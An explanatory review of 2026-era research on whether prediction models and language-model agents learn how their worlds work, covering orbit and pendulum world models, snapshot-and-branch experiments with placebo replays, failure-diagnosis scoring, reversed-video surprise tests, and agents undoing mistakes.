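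Researchers simulated planets orbiting suns under Newton's laws and recorded their positions at regular intervals. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, learned to predict the next position. It predicted orbits accurately, even in solar systems it had not seen.

Then they trained the network further on a small set of examples that gave the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. A network that already represented the motion in Newton's terms should need few examples to predict the other forces correctly, but this one predicted them poorly. When the team searched for the formula that best described its predictions, they got a different, nonsensical law of gravity for each slice of the data.

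The force test is one case of a general method, which Vafa and colleagues call an *inductive bias probe*. It examines how a network generalises from a few examples. In a world with finitely many states, such as the board game Othello, the experimenter gives each state a random label of 0 or 1, trains the network on a few labelled examples, and looks at its guesses for the rest. After many rounds with new labels, two numbers summarise the result:

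- respecting state = P(same guess | two inputs lead to the same state)
- distinguishing state = 1 − P(same guess | two inputs lead to different states)

If two sequences of moves produce the same Othello board, a network should make the same guess for both, and it should often make different guesses for different boards. A network that always guesses 0 scores perfectly on the first measure and zero on the second, so the experimenter needs both. Networks trained on Othello tended to group boards by which moves were legal next, which is what they were trained to predict, rather than by the position of the pieces.

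The theorems give no reason to expect the orbit network to have learned Newton's law. It is a predictor, not an agent, and it had only one task, in worlds that nobody altered. Kepler's ellipses are enough for that task. The network's failure on forces shows that good prediction alone is weak evidence that a model has learned the underlying laws.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced much of the network's failure to learn the law of gravity to the way it received its data, so the failure doesn't show that such networks can't learn the law. The original design cut each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin an unrelated random code, so the network had to learn which bins were neighbours. It had only partly done so after training on 20 billion pieces of data. The best linear readout of a planet's position from the learned codes explained 86% of the variation,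 and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud. Without an accurate representation of distance, the network was unlikely to represent a force that depends on it.

Liu and colleagues gave the network continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. Given a long record of past positions, the network fitted ellipses, as Kepler had. When it was limited to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of Newton's forces. That restriction is a substantial hint, because it builds in the assumption that the next position depends only on the last few. Still, the same kind of network learned either account of the orbits, depending on choices that don't refer to gravity.

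The training task can matter as much as the input. Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, built small worlds in which a general rule, such as "right undoes left", implied the results of moves left out of training. Networks given every intermediate state fitted the training moves but got under 1% of the missing ones right. Networks trained to predict the result of two moves without being given the state in between got 96% of the missing ones right, averaged over three kinds of rule.

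### A pendulum model against a memoriser

A network can also predict well because it has stored many similar episodes. In *Recovered or Memorized?*, Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026) measured how well a network could predict from stored episodes alone. They studied TD-MPC2, an agent that learns a world model, on the task of swinging a pendulum upright. The agent compresses each observation into an internal state, predicts how that state will change, and uses those predictions to plan. Since it uses a model by design, the open question is whether the model follows the pendulum's physics.

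The *Anchored Recovery Certification* procedure places the agent's predictions on a scale between the best of several crude substitutes and a perfect simulator. The most important substitute is a *memoriser*, which finds the stored observation closest to the current one, looks up what came next, and repeats. The others are a memoriser that searches a compressed version of the data, an untrained network, and a rule that nothing ever moves.

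The score depends on the Fréchet distance between the predicted and true paths, which is the length of the shortest leash that would let a person walk all of one path and a dog all of the other, with neither turning back. A perfect prediction scores 1, and predicting no movement scores 0. The score does not penalize a prediction that follows the right path at the wrong speed, so it is a lenient test of physics.

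The team trained 35 agents, five for each of seven settings. In the standard setting, the results were:

| Steps predicted ahead | TD-MPC2's model | Best substitute | Error after a nudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.47 (memoriser) | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.58 | 0.28 (memoriser) | 1.61 |
| 25 | −0.01 | 0 (no movement) | 2.09 |

At ten steps, the trained models beat the memoriser on average in all seven settings, and the difference was statistically significant in six. At five steps, the difference was significant in only two, perhaps because recall works well over short stretches. At 25 steps, the trained models did not reliably beat the baseline that predicts no movement.

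The comparison may favour the trained models. The memoriser could look things up in only a quarter of the recorded data. The team scored it and the trained models on the other three quarters, which came from the store of experience TD-MPC2 learns from. A memoriser with access to the same experience would be a stricter control.

The last column of the table comes from an intervention. Francisco and colleagues changed the agent's internal state in a way that corresponded to a change in the pendulum, let the model predict what would follow, and compared the predicted effect with the simulator's:

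error = |predicted change − true change| / |true change|

(The formula omits a small constant that prevents division by zero.) A model that predicts no effect has an error of 1. At five steps, the average errors for the seven settings ranged from 0.84 to 1.05. At ten and 25 steps, all seven averages were above 1, so the models predicted the effect of changing the pendulum's motion less accurately than if they had predicted no effect. The same models had outperformed the memoriser at ten steps without an intervention.

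The interventions used states outside the agents' normal experience, with the pendulum moving unusually fast, so unfamiliarity may explain part of the error. The team also used a simple linear map to translate internal states into observations, which would make a model look worse than it is if it encoded the physics in a more complicated way. Running the same interventions on states the agents had often visited would help show whether the error came from a wrong model or an unfamiliar situation.

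## Physics puzzles and agent runs restarted from a saved state

To score the pendulum model's predictions after a nudge, the experimenters needed to know the nudge's true effect. A simulator can provide this through snapshot and branch, which runs the same saved state forward twice with the same random seed and applies the nudge in only one run. The T-maze experimenters used this method to find out what steered an agent. Others have since used it to find out which object made a physics puzzle's solution work and which mistake made a language-model agent fail.

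### Why the branches share a seed

Suppose a ball rolls along a table and stops after 100 cm in still air. A draught either carries it 10 cm further or holds it back by 10 cm, with equal probability. Polishing the table adds 2 cm, and an experimenter wants to measure this. If each run has its own seed, four equally likely things can happen:

| Draught, unpolished run | Draught, polished run | Unpolished | Polished | Difference |
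|---|---|---|---|---|
| +10 | +10 | 110 cm | 112 cm | +2 cm |
| +10 | −10 | 110 cm | 92 cm | −18 cm |
| −10 | +10 | 90 cm | 112 cm | +22 cm |
| −10 | −10 | 90 cm | 92 cm | +2 cm |

The average difference is correct, but the standard deviation of a single difference is about 14 cm. The experimenter would need about 200 pairs of runs to reduce the standard error of the average to 1 cm. With a shared seed, both runs get the same draught, so only the first and last rows can occur. A single pair then gives exactly 2 cm.

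For any two outcomes A and B,

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

Each variance here is 100. Separate seeds make the covariance 0, so the variance of the difference is 200. A shared seed makes the covariance 100, so the noise cancels. If polishing helps more in one draught than in the other, the noise cancels only partly, and the experimenter needs several seeds to find the average effect.

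In *CAMO*, Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026) apply this design to simulated societies of language-model agents. They run pairs of simulations that differ in one variable and hold other sources of randomness fixed. They accept a causal arrow only if the effect is consistently nonzero and has the same direction across configurations.

### The INTERPHYRE puzzles

*Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) introduces INTERPHYRE, a collection of two-dimensional physics puzzles. The player chooses the position and size of a red ball, and the simulator then lets everything fall, roll and collide. A goal might be to keep a green ball in contact with a purple floor for three seconds. There are 25 levels with 10,000 layouts each, and a search program has confirmed that every layout can be solved.

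Once the seed fixes the layout, placing the red ball in the same spot produces exactly the same motion, so one pair of branches is enough to measure the effect of a change in that run.

A snapshot has to record the objects' positions and velocities, as well as which objects are touching and for how long. Without the contact times, if the green ball had already rested on the floor for two of the required three seconds, a restored run would start counting from zero.

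Experimenters can set the simulator to save its state at an event, such as the moment two objects touch, instead of at a numbered time step. The same collision happens at different steps in different layouts, so if every run were saved at the same step, some would restart before the collision and others after it.

### One deflector, two solutions

In the catapult level, the red ball drops onto one side of a lever and flings the green ball towards a basket. A nearby black ball can deflect the green ball. Chandra and colleagues compared successful solutions in two layouts. In layout 8 the green ball bounces off the black ball into the basket, while in layout 5 it flies in directly.

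They saved each run when the red ball hit the lever, let it continue for 30 steps until the green ball was in the air, and then made one change:

| Layout | No change | Deflector removed | Red ball shrunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (bounce) | Success | Failure | Success |
| 5 (direct flight) | Success | Success | Failure |

Whether the deflector matters therefore depends on the strategy. An analyst who pooled the two layouts would find that removing it causes failure half the time, and would miss that only one of the solutions needs it. Similarly, if removing a cue makes no difference while an agent follows one plan, the agent may still rely on that cue when it follows another.

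The layout changes along with the strategy, so other differences between the two scenes might contribute to the result. The example would be cleaner if both solutions came from the same layout.

The branches also show that a change mattered, but not how. Chandra and colleagues say that shrinking the red ball spoils layout 5 because it alters the launch. But in their published procedure, the green ball is already in the air when the red ball shrinks, so the smaller ball must have affected something later, perhaps another collision, and it would take another branch to find out what.

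The strategy also mattered in a preliminary study that looked for physical knowledge inside a language model, Qwen3-8B. The study used the model's internal activity to predict the outcomes of altered branches, and the predictions were better than chance only when the analysis took into account which strategy solved each layout.

### How the experimenting agents did

Chandra and colleagues also built language-model agents that can inspect a puzzle, try out placements and trace where the balls go, with at most 25 turns per puzzle. In their system, HExA, a second language model compares successful and failed attempts on practice layouts and writes notes for later attempts. The notes are then fixed, and the agent tackles new layouts. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the two hardest levels:

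| Set-up | Catapult | Pass the Parcel |
|---|---|---|
| No experiments | 0% | 0% |
| Experiments, starting afresh on each puzzle | 11% | 20% |
| Experiments plus notes from practice | 82.7% | 96% |

GPT-6 Astra improved from 6% to 100% on one of these levels and from 0% to 76% on the other. Notes written for the wrong level did not help Sonnet. On another level, Two Body Problem, it succeeded 9.3% of the time with such notes, 12% without notes, and 50% with notes written for that level.

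One catapult puzzle shows how the agent used its notes. The target was at position 3.50. Following the notes, the agent first dropped the red ball from height −0.5, and the green ball landed at 4.78. The agent then raised the drop height to 0, which should have shortened the throw a little, but the green ball landed behind the catapult, at −0.92. Using the advice in its notes for such jumps, the agent tried the midpoint, −0.25, and the green ball landed at 3.29, close enough to succeed.

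The notes contain some causal knowledge, since they describe how changing the drop height affects the throw. They also contain a search method that works even if the agent doesn't know why the ball lands where it does. Averaged over the two levels, Sonnet solved 19% of puzzles with the notes but no experiments, or 45% when it reasoned for longer. It solved 90% when it had the notes and was told only whether each attempt had succeeded, and 91% when it could also see the motion.

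The high solve rates are therefore better evidence that the agent searches efficiently than that it has an accurate model of the catapult. A more direct test would be to weaken gravity and tell the agent about the change. Chandra and colleagues show that a placement that works under normal gravity sends the ball past the basket when gravity is weaker. An agent that understood the catapult should choose a gentler launch on its first attempt.

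### Replaying the original action as a placebo

When an agent fails a long task, another model can read the record and say what went wrong. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, test such diagnoses by acting on them. Their runs come from the simulated back office of an online shop, where a language-model worker looks up policies, issues refunds and sends emails. After a failed run, a diagnosing model names one step and one action to put in its place. The test then goes as follows:

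1. The program restores the shop to its state just before that step.
2. It carries out the replacement action and shows the worker the result.
3. The same worker continues from there to the end of the task, five separate times.
4. As a placebo, the program returns to the same step, repeats the worker's original action, and again lets the worker continue five times.

The score for replacing action a_t with a′ at step t is

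score = (successes after a′) / 5 − (successes after a_t) / 5

For example, if the worker succeeds in four of five continuations after the replacement and in one of five after its original action (the placebo), the score is 80 − 20 = 60 points. Subtracting the placebo rate removes successes that the worker would have achieved without the diagnosis. These can be common. When Canale and Soulis repeated the worker's own action at a randomly chosen step, the worker went on to succeed 27.7% of the time.

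The placebo has to start from the same step as the repair, because the chance of recovery varies within a run. In one run of 44 steps, the worker had failed to send a complete email to the customer. The placebo, which repeats the worker's own action, led to success in none of five continuations from step 34, three of five from step 42 and one of five from step 43. Seven of the 13 diagnosing models proposed a new email at step 43, and all five continuations succeeded, for a score of 80. Another model changed the refund at step 42, and all five continuations failed. Its score was −60, because three of the five placebo continuations from that step had succeeded.

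The repaired and placebo branches share a saved state but not the worker's random choices. Sharing a seed would probably remove little noise, because once the worker reads a different result, the same random numbers can select different words and lead to different actions. If the true success rates were 80% and 20%, a single run's score from five continuations of each branch would have a standard error of about 25 points, so only averages over many runs are informative.

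Drawing new random choices also changes what the test measures. Branching a catapult run shows whether that same run would have succeeded, while restarting the worker shows how likely it is to succeed from that point if one action is different.

### What the repairs showed

Canale and Soulis used 62 failed runs. In each, the worker had failed at least two of three fresh attempts at the task, and it seldom recovered when they replayed its first irreversible action. The diagnosing models averaged from 32.3 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 51.3 for Grok 4.7. None of the 78 differences between pairs of models was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. There were five runs that no model could repair. Letting Haiku reason longer raised its score to 47.4, so the ranking also depends on settings.

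A diagnosing model can also take shortcuts. Older tests compare its answer with a label marking the decisive step. Canale and Soulis cite a finding that always naming the last step is correct 67% to 96% of the time in such tests. When they forced GPT-6.1 Sol to change the last step, its score fell from 45.2 to 28.1. The shortcut is therefore less effective under replay, though the model still kept more than half of its original score.

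A successful repair doesn't show where the failure began. If the worker skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40, either making it read the policy or correcting the refund can lead to success. If the corridor's door is shut because the timer did not fire, pulling the lever usually opens it, although the lever was not at fault. Canale and Soulis accept this limit and say a study of why agents fail would also need labels.

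### Checking that a restored state is complete

*Belayer* (2026), which is about recovering from crashes during training, requires a fully restored language-model agent to have its files, its running programs and the text the model has seen all come from the same point in the run. Repeating actions from an uncertain state is unsafe because some actions have a further effect each time, as when a repeated refund pays the customer twice.

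*SWE-Residual* (2026) checks that an agent can work in the restored copy of a saved state, and that the original tests still run on it, before letting coding agents continue from there. Canale and Soulis use a stricter check. Their program rebuilds each state by re-executing the recorded actions and continues only if every result matches the original exactly.

Another check is to restore the same state several times and compare the copies. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) reports 144 such checks with five copies each, and all 144 passed. The researchers also planted 45 small errors, such as one changed cell in a grid, and the check detected all of them. But the check cannot detect what the snapshot leaves out. If a snapshot of a physics puzzle omitted how long two balls had been touching, all five copies would start with the same wrong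 value for it and would still match.

In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) reduce the risk of overlooking information missing from a saved state by comparing restored copies with the original run. They use the same fixed script to control five restored copies and one run that continues without being restored, then check that all six end in the same state. All six matched for each of the 200 states tested in AgentCE-Bench, where agents fill in a grid, and each of the 20 in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps. The check can reveal missing information only if the script does something that depends on it.

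The AppWorld restorations include the database and the agent's written history, but not the state of the program that runs the agent's code, so every continuation starts with a fresh copy of that program. Comparisons between continuations are still fair, but they don't show how the agent would have done without the interruption.

Pakhomov and colleagues also re-ran the recorded code from all 1,040 AppWorld continuations. The final database matched exactly in 1,037 of them. The other three differed only in a randomly drawn delivery time, which restoring the state had not held constant.

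### When the agent's memory does not match the world

The same study shows what can happen if an experimenter rewinds the world but not the agent's memory. Pakhomov and colleagues froze AppWorld runs just after an agent had changed the database. They then varied whether the database contained the change and whether the agent's history showed it as successful. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continued from each combination, with these average success rates:

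| Agent's history | Change missing from database | Change present in database |
|---|---|---|
| Change succeeded | 28.5% | 48.8% |
| Change failed | 45.4% | 38.5% |

The agents did better when their history matched the database. Rewinding only the database leaves the agent with a record of a change that no longer exists (the top-left combination). The success rate in that case was 17 points lower than with a matching history. If such a mismatch affected only one branch of an experiment, the experimenter could mistake its effect for that of the intended change.

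Whether the histories were true may not explain the whole difference, because they also differed in detail. The failure message stated that no data had changed, while the success message was the app's ordinary reply.

In AgentCE-Bench, Pakhomov and colleagues started from 319 states in which an agent had entered a wrong value in a grid. When they rewrote the agent's history to show the right value but left the wrong one in the grid, the share of upcoming entries that agents got right fell from 50% to 44%. When they instead added a note stating the correct value, agents got 66% right, compared with 51% when the note was the same length but uninformative.

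The uninformative note is another kind of placebo, since adding any text might affect a language model. It made no clear difference here, but in a separate AppWorld experiment a similar note improved Claude Sonnet 5's results by 6.7 points. Experiments that edit an agent's memory therefore need a control for the effect of making any edit at all.

### Runs that drift apart on live websites

Experimenters usually cannot save and restore a live website. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) met this difficulty in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, which studies why a web agent invents buttons and search boxes that are not on the page. The agent, based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had to choose from a list of available actions, but 32.6% of its 2,071 actions were not on the list.

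The researchers wanted pairs of nearly identical situations in which the agent chose a valid action in one and invented an action in the other. They took cases where it had chosen a valid action, deleted that action from the list of available actions and ran the agent again. It invented an action in only 38% of these cases. One step later, the agent chose the same action in the original and altered runs in 28% of pairs. The similarity between the pages in the two runs, measured by shared words, had fallen from 1 to 0.52.

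The 38% figure means that deleting an action often leaves the agent with another valid choice, not that the branching went wrong. Deleting an action is therefore a poor way to produce the contrast the researchers wanted. The runs also drift apart, as they will after any change with consequences. This is not a fault, but it prevents a step-by-step comparison of the model's internal activity, because the page, the history and the available actions soon all differ.

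Experimenters can still compare how the runs end, but a live page can change between two runs for reasons unrelated to the experiment. Repeated runs with the original list, like Canale and Soulis's placebo, would show how much runs differ without the experimental change. Even when an experimenter can freeze the state and change one declared factor, *Testing Agentic Service Systems* (2026) requires a study to report its controls, its repeats and any remaining confounders before it attributes the difference to that factor.

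## Running the world backwards: reversed video, undo tasks and reversible rules

In those experiments, the experimenter did the rewinding, but reversal can also be part of the test. Researchers show a model events in the wrong order, ask an agent to undo a change, or propose worlds whose rules run equally well in both directions. They reason that a system that knows how a world works should notice when events run backwards and know how to put things back. But reversing events changes more than the order of cause and effect, and an agent can often undo a change without knowing how it came about.

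### Surprise at reversed video

The psychologists Leslie and Keeble showed infants films played backwards. The infants were more surprised when the film showed one thing causing another than when it did not. In *YoCausal*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) apply the same idea to 13 open-source video-generation models.

These are diffusion models, which learn to make videos by removing random noise from noisy ones. To measure a model's surprise at a clip, the team adds noise, has the model estimate what was added, and records the error. A large error roughly means that the model treats the clip as improbable. The team does this at ten noise levels, using the same noise for the clip and its reversal, and calculates two scores:

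- Reverse Surprise Index (RSI) = the share of clips with a larger error backwards than forwards
- Causality Cognition Index (CCI) = RSI for clips that show cause and effect − RSI for clips that don't

A model that could not tell the two directions apart would score about 50% on the first and 0 on the second.

The subtraction is necessary because a model can detect reversal without knowing anything about causes. A car on a motorway looks odd in reverse just because cars seldom drive backwards. A reversed clip of a hammer shattering a vase has unusual motion too, but it also shows the effect before its cause. If the unusual motion is equally noticeable in both groups of clips, it cancels out. Gemini 3.0 Pro, a model that can interpret video, sorted the 1,232 clips into the two groups.

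| | RSI, all clips | RSI, cause and effect | RSI, no cause and effect | CCI, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 79.1% | 85.1% | 76.4% | 8.7 |
| LTX-Video-2B | 58.9% | 58.0% | 58.2% | −0.2 |
| Wan2.2-A14B | 54.2% | 55.7% | 50.2% | 5.5 |
| Wan2.1-14B | 53.2% | 54.8% | 48.9% | 5.9 |
| Wan2.1-1.3B | 45.5% | 46.9% | 41.6% | 5.4 |

LTX-Video-2B was the best model at telling forward videos from reversed ones, but it did equally well whether or not the videos showed cause and effect. Wan2.1-14B had the highest CCI. The smallest Wan model's CCI was nearly as high, although it rated the forward version as more surprising more than half the time in both groups of videos. Xie and colleagues accept that the CCI is unreliable when the RSI is low.

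The low scores suggest that the error measures something besides expectations about events. On 500 clips of everyday scenes, 11 of the 13 models had an RSI between 26% and 38%, far too low to be chance, so something made the reversed clips easier for them to denoise. The other two were LTX models, which compress each picture much more heavily than the others before processing it, so the score may depend partly on how a model encodes video.

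The subtraction removes such effects only if they are equally strong in both groups. The team checked that the groups contain similar amounts of motion, but the kinds of change may still differ. Clips with an obvious cause probably include more breaking and spilling. A model could learn that fragments never reassemble without learning that the hammer broke the vase. Clips of one-way changes with no visible cause, such as ice melting on a table, would make a better comparison.

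Another complication is that the models received the forward clip's caption in both directions, so a reversed clip could be surprising because it did not match its caption. In a test of three models without captions, HunyuanVideo's CCI fell from −0.3 to −3.0 and CogVideoX-5B's rose from 5.1 to 6.2. These shifts are sizeable relative to the best model's score of 5.9.

Some evidence suggests that the scores reflect what the models generate. Forty people compared pairs of generated videos and judged which showed more plausible cause and effect. Their ranking of the models agreed fairly well with a ranking based on RSI and CCI combined (a rank correlation of 0.67, where 1 means identical rankings). But larger models also tended to rank higher (0.66), so general ability may explain part of the agreement.

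All of this concerns video models, which, unlike agents, choose no actions. Xie and colleagues say they are studying visible cause and effect, not interventions. The method also fails for events that look the same forwards and backwards, such as the swinging balls of a Newton's cradle.

### Counting which changes go one way

An agent's runs show which changes it seldom reverses. In *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), a network learns to put pairs of moments from an agent's runs in chronological order. If two events always come in the same order, there is probably an irreversible step between them, meaning one the agent cannot undo.

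The resulting score is called *precedence*. Sorstkins, Tariq and Bilal (2025), in *Learning to Undo*, write it as a ratio of counts. For a change from state x to state y:

precedence = (pairs of visits in which y comes after x) / (all pairs of one visit to x and one to y)

If a door latches open, five successive observations of it might be shut, shut, shut, open, open. Pairing each shut moment with each open one gives six pairs. The open moment comes later in all six, so the score is 6/6 = 1. If the agent can also close the door, the observations might be shut, open, shut, open, shut. The open moment then comes later in three of the six pairs, so the score is 3/6 = 0.5. A score near 1 suggests a one-way change, and a score near 0.5 suggests a reversible one.

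The score is also 1 if the agent can close the door but never does, because its run is again shut, shut, shut, open, open. *There Is No Turning Back* warns that an agent's habits can look like irreversibility in this way. Sorstkins and colleagues add that a network that compares only moments close together will miss changes that take a long time to reverse.

The door example shows that counting is enough to judge whether a familiar action is reversible, so an agent that avoids irreversible actions need not know what makes them irreversible. Google's *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2021), an account of the same work for general readers, states that judging reversibility requires a working knowledge of the environment's physics. That may be true of unfamiliar actions.

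Sorstkins and colleagues instead record how often the agent returns to a state within a fixed number of steps. This is simpler, but a return that the agent never attempts still counts as impossible. They combine this measure with a rollback that puts the agent back in its previous state when a move looks bad. In a grid world with a cliff, falls dropped by more than 99.8%. They attribute the gains mainly to the rollback, which rewinds the world for the agent, so the result does not show that the agent learned to undo anything.

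### A learned arrow of time

Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, train a network to give each state a number, h, that tends to rise as time passes. In one version, they choose h to maximise

average of [h(next) − h(now)] − λ × average of [h(next) − h(now)]²

The first part rewards increases in h, and the second, weighted by λ, keeps h from growing without limit. Suppose a door is the only thing that changes, and a share r of its changes are openings. If d is h(open) − h(shut), each change contributes (2r − 1)d − λd² on average, which is largest when d = (2r − 1)/(2λ). This makes d equal to 1/(2λ) if every change is an opening and 0 if openings and closings are equally common. Like precedence, h therefore detects whether changes go mostly one way.

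In one experiment, an agent wandered at random around a seven-by-seven grid, breaking any vase it walked into. The learned h stayed level as the agent moved and rose by roughly the same amount with each broken vase, so h was in effect a count of broken vases. In the puzzle game Sokoban, where the player can push boxes but not pull them, h rose sharply when a box ended up against a wall.

The agent moved at random because a random agent seldom repairs anything. If the recordings came from someone who repairs pottery, broken vases would come first and whole ones later, and h would point the other way. But a random agent also seldom reaches the harder parts of a complicated world.

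The method can itself learn a shortcut. When Rahaman and colleagues added a clock to the network's input, h rose steadily with the clock, which indicates the order of events very well but has no effect on the vases. The jumps in h when vases broke mostly remained visible. Even without the clock, h depends on states and not on actions, so it can register that a vase has broken without containing information about what breaks vases.

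The world must also be *dissipative*, meaning roughly that energy or information is lost, so some changes go mostly one way. The team showed this with Mountain Car, in which a car moves in a valley. With friction, h was highest for a car at rest at the bottom, and its values roughly traced the shape of the hills. Without friction, the car swings back and forth indefinitely, and h was nearly flat. Gravity and the engine still move the frictionless car, so a flat h does not mean the world has no causes to learn.

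### Asking agents to undo a mistake

An agent's ability to reverse a change is easier to judge if it has a reason to try. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, test this with agents that operate a desktop computer by looking at the screen and using the mouse and keyboard:

1. The agent completes a task, such as editing a presentation. The team replays its actions three times and keeps the run only if every replay succeeds.
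2. The team replays the run up to a chosen point. The same model, now told to go wrong, takes a step or two off course (five in a harder version).
3. The agent gets a limited number of steps from there.
4. The team replays the rest of the original actions. The agent passes if these still complete the task and the restored screen almost exactly matches the original.

The replay in step 4 catches changes that the screen does not show, such as an altered settings file, but only if they affect the rest of the task. If the agent deleted an unrelated file, the test could miss the deletion.

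In one condition, nobody tells the agent to restore anything, and it simply carries on with the user's task. These are the shares of cases in which agents restored the earlier state anyway, on tasks from the Linux benchmark OSWorld:

| Agent | Up to 2 steps | Up to 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27.0% | 6.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.9% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0% | 5.3% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 7.3% | 7.8% |
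| EvoCUA-32B | 0.9% | 1.4% |

None of these is among the strongest models now available. The first three did worse when they had more steps. An inability to undo would not explain this, since an agent with ten steps can do anything it could do with two. More likely, they fixed the mistake in their own way and moved on, as the user would have wanted. The table therefore measures how often agents happen to return to the exact earlier state rather than their ability to do so.

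In the other condition, the team told the agent to restore the earlier state and showed it a picture of that state. The success rate rose by 17.9 percentage points on average across the Linux and Windows tasks, though even the best agents sometimes failed. Bang and colleagues conclude that current agents seldom use their ability to recover.

They found smaller gains for EvoCUA and UI-TARS, two models with extensive further training on computer tasks, and suggest that training only on runs that go forward to completion may weaken the ability to go back. This is plausible because such runs contain few examples of undoing, but the models compared differ in many other ways. The tasks also varied between models, because each model had to recover from points in its own successful runs. For example, presentation software accounted for 38% of EvoCUA's short OSWorld cases and 13% of UI-TARS's.

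The explanation also doesn't fit the two specialised models equally well. In a check that varied their settings, EvoCUA restored the state in at most 4% of short OSWorld cases when told to, while UI-TARS did so in 27% to 32%. Without instructions, UI-TARS restored it in only 7% to 12% of cases, so its gain was about as large as the average. EvoCUA did better on Windows, at 14% to 20%. A more direct test would train copies of one model on the same tasks, some with examples of recovery and some without.

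An incomplete undo can also cause new mistakes. After one failed restoration, an agent acted as if it had worked, scrolling to look for Times New Roman in a font menu that was no longer open. When Bang and colleagues added a recovery step to full tasks, the success rate fell from 54.9% to 51.6% for EvoCUA and rose from 70.3% to 71.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With only two runs of each set-up, neither difference is reliable.

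### Worlds in which every state has one past

On a desktop computer, many different histories can lead to the same screen and files, but some simulated worlds rule this out. A *cellular automaton* is a grid of cells, each live or dead, that all change together according to a fixed local rule. In the best known, Conway's Game of Life, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step.

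Life cannot be run backwards reliably. A single live cell has no live neighbours, so it dies and leaves the grid blank. A blank ten-by-ten grid could therefore have come from any of the 100 grids with one live cell, or from another blank grid, so the question of what it looked like one step earlier has at least 101 correct answers.

Critters is an automaton designed to avoid this. It divides the grid into two-by-two blocks and shifts the division by one cell diagonally at every other step. Each block changes as follows:

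- With two live cells, it stays the same.
- With none, one or four, every cell switches between live and dead.
- With three, every cell switches, and the block then turns by 180 degrees.

A block has 16 possible patterns, and the rule never turns two of them into the same pattern. Blocks with no live cells become blocks with four and vice versa, the four patterns with one live cell become the four with three, and those with three become the four with one. Anyone who knows a block's current pattern and how the grid was divided can look up the pattern it came from.

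In general, suppose a world has finitely many complete states and an update rule F. The rule is *one-to-one* if different states always lead to different states:

F(x) = F(y) only if x = y

If there are N states, F then produces N different results, which must be all N states. So every state has exactly one predecessor, and therefore exactly one state k steps before it. A question about the whole grid's past has one right answer, which a program can check by running the rule backwards.

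Such a rule also preserves evidence. A jam in the corridor left no trace while the lever was up, but in Critters, changing even one cell in the past always produces a different present, so someone who can see the whole grid can detect any past event.

Some AI safety researchers use Conway's Game of Life as a model world for studying agents and optimisation. Others have informally proposed using reversible automata such as Critters instead, because known physics also appears to be reversible at the lowest level. On a finite grid, a reversible rule eventually returns every run to its starting state, which limits what anything inside the grid can achieve permanently. The proposal is meant to help researchers understand such limits. No learning experiment appears to have used reversible automata to test whether an agent knows a world's rules.

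In a straightforward experiment, an agent would watch Critters run forwards, then have to reconstruct what an unfamiliar grid looked like several steps earlier. In Life, an examiner would have to accept any grid that leads to the present one, and a wrong answer would be harder to tell from a legitimate alternative.

This test and the learned arrow of time require opposite kinds of world. If every starting grid in Critters is equally likely, every grid remains equally likely at each later step, so the average of h cannot rise and the best h is flat. An observer who sees only part of a reversible world, or a summary of it, may still find an arrow. In Rahaman and colleagues' explanation of friction, a pendulum seems to lose energy because its recorded state leaves out the microscopic motion that carries the energy away.

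### When an agent's actions are part of the world

An automaton runs by itself, but an agent's environment also responds to actions. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, work out when a model of such an environment can run backwards. They describe the model as a *transducer*, which takes an action and its own current state and then produces an observation and a new state, each with some probability. Their theorem states that it is reversible if and only if

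P(s_t | s_{t+1}, all actions) = P(s_t | s_{t+1}, a_t)

Here s_t is the state before action a_t, and s_{t+1} is the state after it. Given s_{t+1} and a_t, no other action may add information about s_t.

A door starts shut, and the agent may press a button or leave it alone. If each press switches the door between open and shut, the condition holds, because a door that is open after a press must have been shut before it, whatever the agent did earlier. If a press latches the door open for good, the condition fails, because the door was already open before the latest press if the agent had pressed the button earlier, and shut if it hadn't.

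When the condition holds, Bayes' rule gives the probabilities for stepping backwards:

P(observation, earlier state | action, later state) = P(observation, later state | action, earlier state) × P(earlier state | action) / P(later state | action)

This reversibility is looser than that of a one-to-one rule, because it gives probabilities for possible pasts instead of a single past. Rosas and colleagues show that every model without actions is reversible in this sense. Even Life is, once someone specifies how likely each starting grid is. The blank grid still has many possible pasts, but each has a definite probability.

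The theorem is meant for experimenters. After watching an agent reach a bad outcome in a simulation, an experimenter could start from that outcome, generate likely routes to it, and look for the point where things went wrong. If the model is not reversible, the experimenter can still use the full record of actions and observations to calculate how likely each starting state was. The paper proves these results without testing any agents, and only the experimenter's model runs backwards, so the theorem does not measure what an agent has learned.

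### From undoing to understanding

An agent can know how a world works and still be unable to reverse it. Someone who knows the Game of Life's rule perfectly can't work out which grid came before a blank one, because many different grids lead to it. Even when only one past is possible, it may be hard to compute. For example, multiplying two large prime numbers is easy, but recovering them from the product can be extremely hard. Reversal can also take skills that prediction doesn't, as people who know that a dropped vase will break usually can't mend it.

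*Time Reversal as Self-Supervision* (2018) uses the fact that taking a scene apart is often much easier than putting it together. The agent starts from the finished arrangement, disturbs it at random and learns from the recording in reverse. The reversed recording gives the agent the states to pass through on the way to the goal but not the actions to take, because the action that leads from one state to the next is generally not the one that leads back.

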